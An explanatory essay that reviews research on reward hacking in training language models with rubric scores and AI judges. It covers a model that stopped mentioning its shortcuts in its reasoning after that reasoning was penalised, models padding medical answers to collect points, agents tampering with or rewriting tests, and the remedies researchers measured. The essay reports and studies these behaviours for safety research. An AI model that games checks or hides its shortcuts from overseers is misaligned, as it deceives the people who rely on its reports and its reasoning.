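Half of the highest-scoring attempt's apparent lead is noise, but that attempt is still much better than a typical one and has only about an 8% chance of being worse than average. Its quality rises slowly with more attempts. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 standard deviations above average on the score and 1.9 on quality.

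This only works if the correlation also holds among the very highest scores. If one attempt in 1,000 tampers with the tests and the judge gives tampering top marks, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts will be one that tampered about 10% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, it almost always will be.

Selection doesn't change the agent, so tampering stays at one attempt in 1,000, but training makes it more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of tampering, about half of all attempts would involve it after ten rounds.

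Most of the experiments below train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, even if the judge scored them too high by mistake.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google has described a case in which training changed what a model wrote about its conduct more than it changed the conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

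The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

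The 61% refers to wording, not to the number of shortcuts the model took openly. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the solutions suggest, there would have been 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number taken silently would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

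In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. The count of silent shortcuts may also miss well-disguised ones, because it depends on recognising them from the solution.

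The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That seems right, since judging a model's conduct requires an honest record of its reasoning.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Developers often train models on rubric scores when a task has no answer key. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this method on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. During training, an AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. A different AI judge then graded the trained model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. This second judge used HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics, and a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

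| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Physicians' criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

The main problem was that the points were added up, so a model could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with easy advice. The Montreal tumour tutor's weighted sum had the same weakness. The researchers could see the problem with adding points before any training, by editing the model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

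A stronger judge solves part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checked the results with a panel of three more capable models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

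But the stronger judge still used a flawed rubric. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

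Judging without a rubric is also unreliable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so at least one of them must be poor at judging the quality of science answers.

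Mathematics avoids this difficulty because it has answer keys. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems using only a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the final answers were correct. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain to style. The problems were very hard for a model of this size, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. With easier problems, the result might have been less extreme.

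### How soon training finds a flaw

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models using judges that deliberately gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. A model trained on HealthBench questions without a bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on the benchmark, while a model trained with the self-praise bonus fell to 36.1. The runs differed only in the bonus, so comparing them gives much clearer evidence of cause than comparing a model before and after training.

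The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. It generally learned sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training was reinforcing that feature anyway.

Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern matters for judging style. A judge is most likely to reward features by mistake when they accompany good work, and training may also exaggerate these features first.

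### Where the gains were real

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training also produced a gain that is hard to dismiss. Training on science rubrics raised the larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 42.9% to 49.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers. That is about 14 more correct answers. The smaller model gained only 3.6 points, which could easily be noise. The science criteria required specific content, such as a particular derivation, so a model couldn't satisfy them just by naming the topic.

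The trained model also improved at writing. Both judges, working without a rubric, preferred it in at least 98% of pairs. The researchers don't know why the problems seen in medicine didn't appear in writing. They suggest that the model may have worked new material into its text instead of adding it at the end.

Developers want to reward coding agents for their conduct because test results miss much of it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent rewarded only for passing can keep making mistakes that it later corrects. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the whole trajectory against a rubric, so two runs with the same test result can get different scores. *Orchard* (2026) supplements the reward for passing with a judge's score for good checking habits, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug.

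The best evidence that conduct matters for these agents comes from training them to copy example runs. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), researchers curated the runs so that they were short and their steps were useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, agents trained on these runs solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of the problems than agents trained on runs chosen mainly for passing the tests, and they cost about 15% less to run. The advantage remained when both groups learned from the same amount of data.

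This supports teaching good conduct, but it doesn't show that a conduct score is safe to use as a reward. The agents copied a fixed set of examples, so they couldn't try thousands of variations and discover which ones fooled a judge. Imitation also did well in the medical experiment, where Qwen3-4B scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria after copying example answers, compared with 26.0 after training on the rubric score. But imitation lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points.

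### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tried to fix the judge, how it adds up points, and the criteria. The table gives results, all out of 100, on measures that were not part of the training reward.

| Change to the training | Measure | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | HealthBench, best result during training | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| Same criteria, grouped | Physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 34.9 |
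| Criteria grouped and rewritten | Physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Shorter answers | Physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 27.1 |
| About half the criteria dropped at random | Stronger judge's score, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| About half the criteria dropped at random | Stronger judge's score, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |

With grouping, a model gets credit for a set of related criteria only if it meets all of them. For example, an answer that meets four of five equally weighted criteria, missing only the one to send the patient to hospital, scores 0.8 when the points are added. If the hospital criterion is grouped with two others, the answer loses credit for all three and scores 0.4. The rewritten version also lists faults, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel a group's credit.

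Even with that version, the trained model still scored 17 points lower than the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Points from each group are still added together, so extra material can still raise the score. Cutting the answers' length by 42% barely helped, which suggests that length was mostly a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

The last two rows come from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which removed a different random selection of criteria from the rubric at each training step, so that the same trick would not earn a model points every time. If several criteria reward nearly the same thing, though, at least one of them will usually remain. With three such criteria, each with a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the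 stronger judge's scores further.

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the model had reached 67.5 without dropout, ten points above the late-training average with dropout.

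Developers need a held-out judge, one whose scores they never use as a reward, to know when to stop training. In the medical run without dropout, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. After that, the training judge's score kept rising while the stronger judge's fell. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per unit of text, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. An imperfect held-out judge can still be useful because developers use it only to select a stopping point.

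Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In each of their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can't detect a bad rubric, because a model can learn a bad rubric thoroughly too.

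Another remedy ties conduct scores to results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a coding model's reasoning only if the code works. The tidy agent whose sales tax function still returns the wrong figure might score 0.9 for conduct and 0 for its result. An equal average would give it 0.45, but Posterior-GRPO's rule would give it 0. An agent that rewrites the tests would still get the reward, so it must not be able to edit them.

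The same survey describes PURE, which bases credit on the weakest step. The agent that worked tidily for 19 turns and changed the test file on one other would then score 0 instead of 0.82. But one of the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues studied also based credit on the weakest step, and the model trained on it learned to write very little, which left few steps to mark wrong. A check on the final answer would have given those near-empty solutions no credit.
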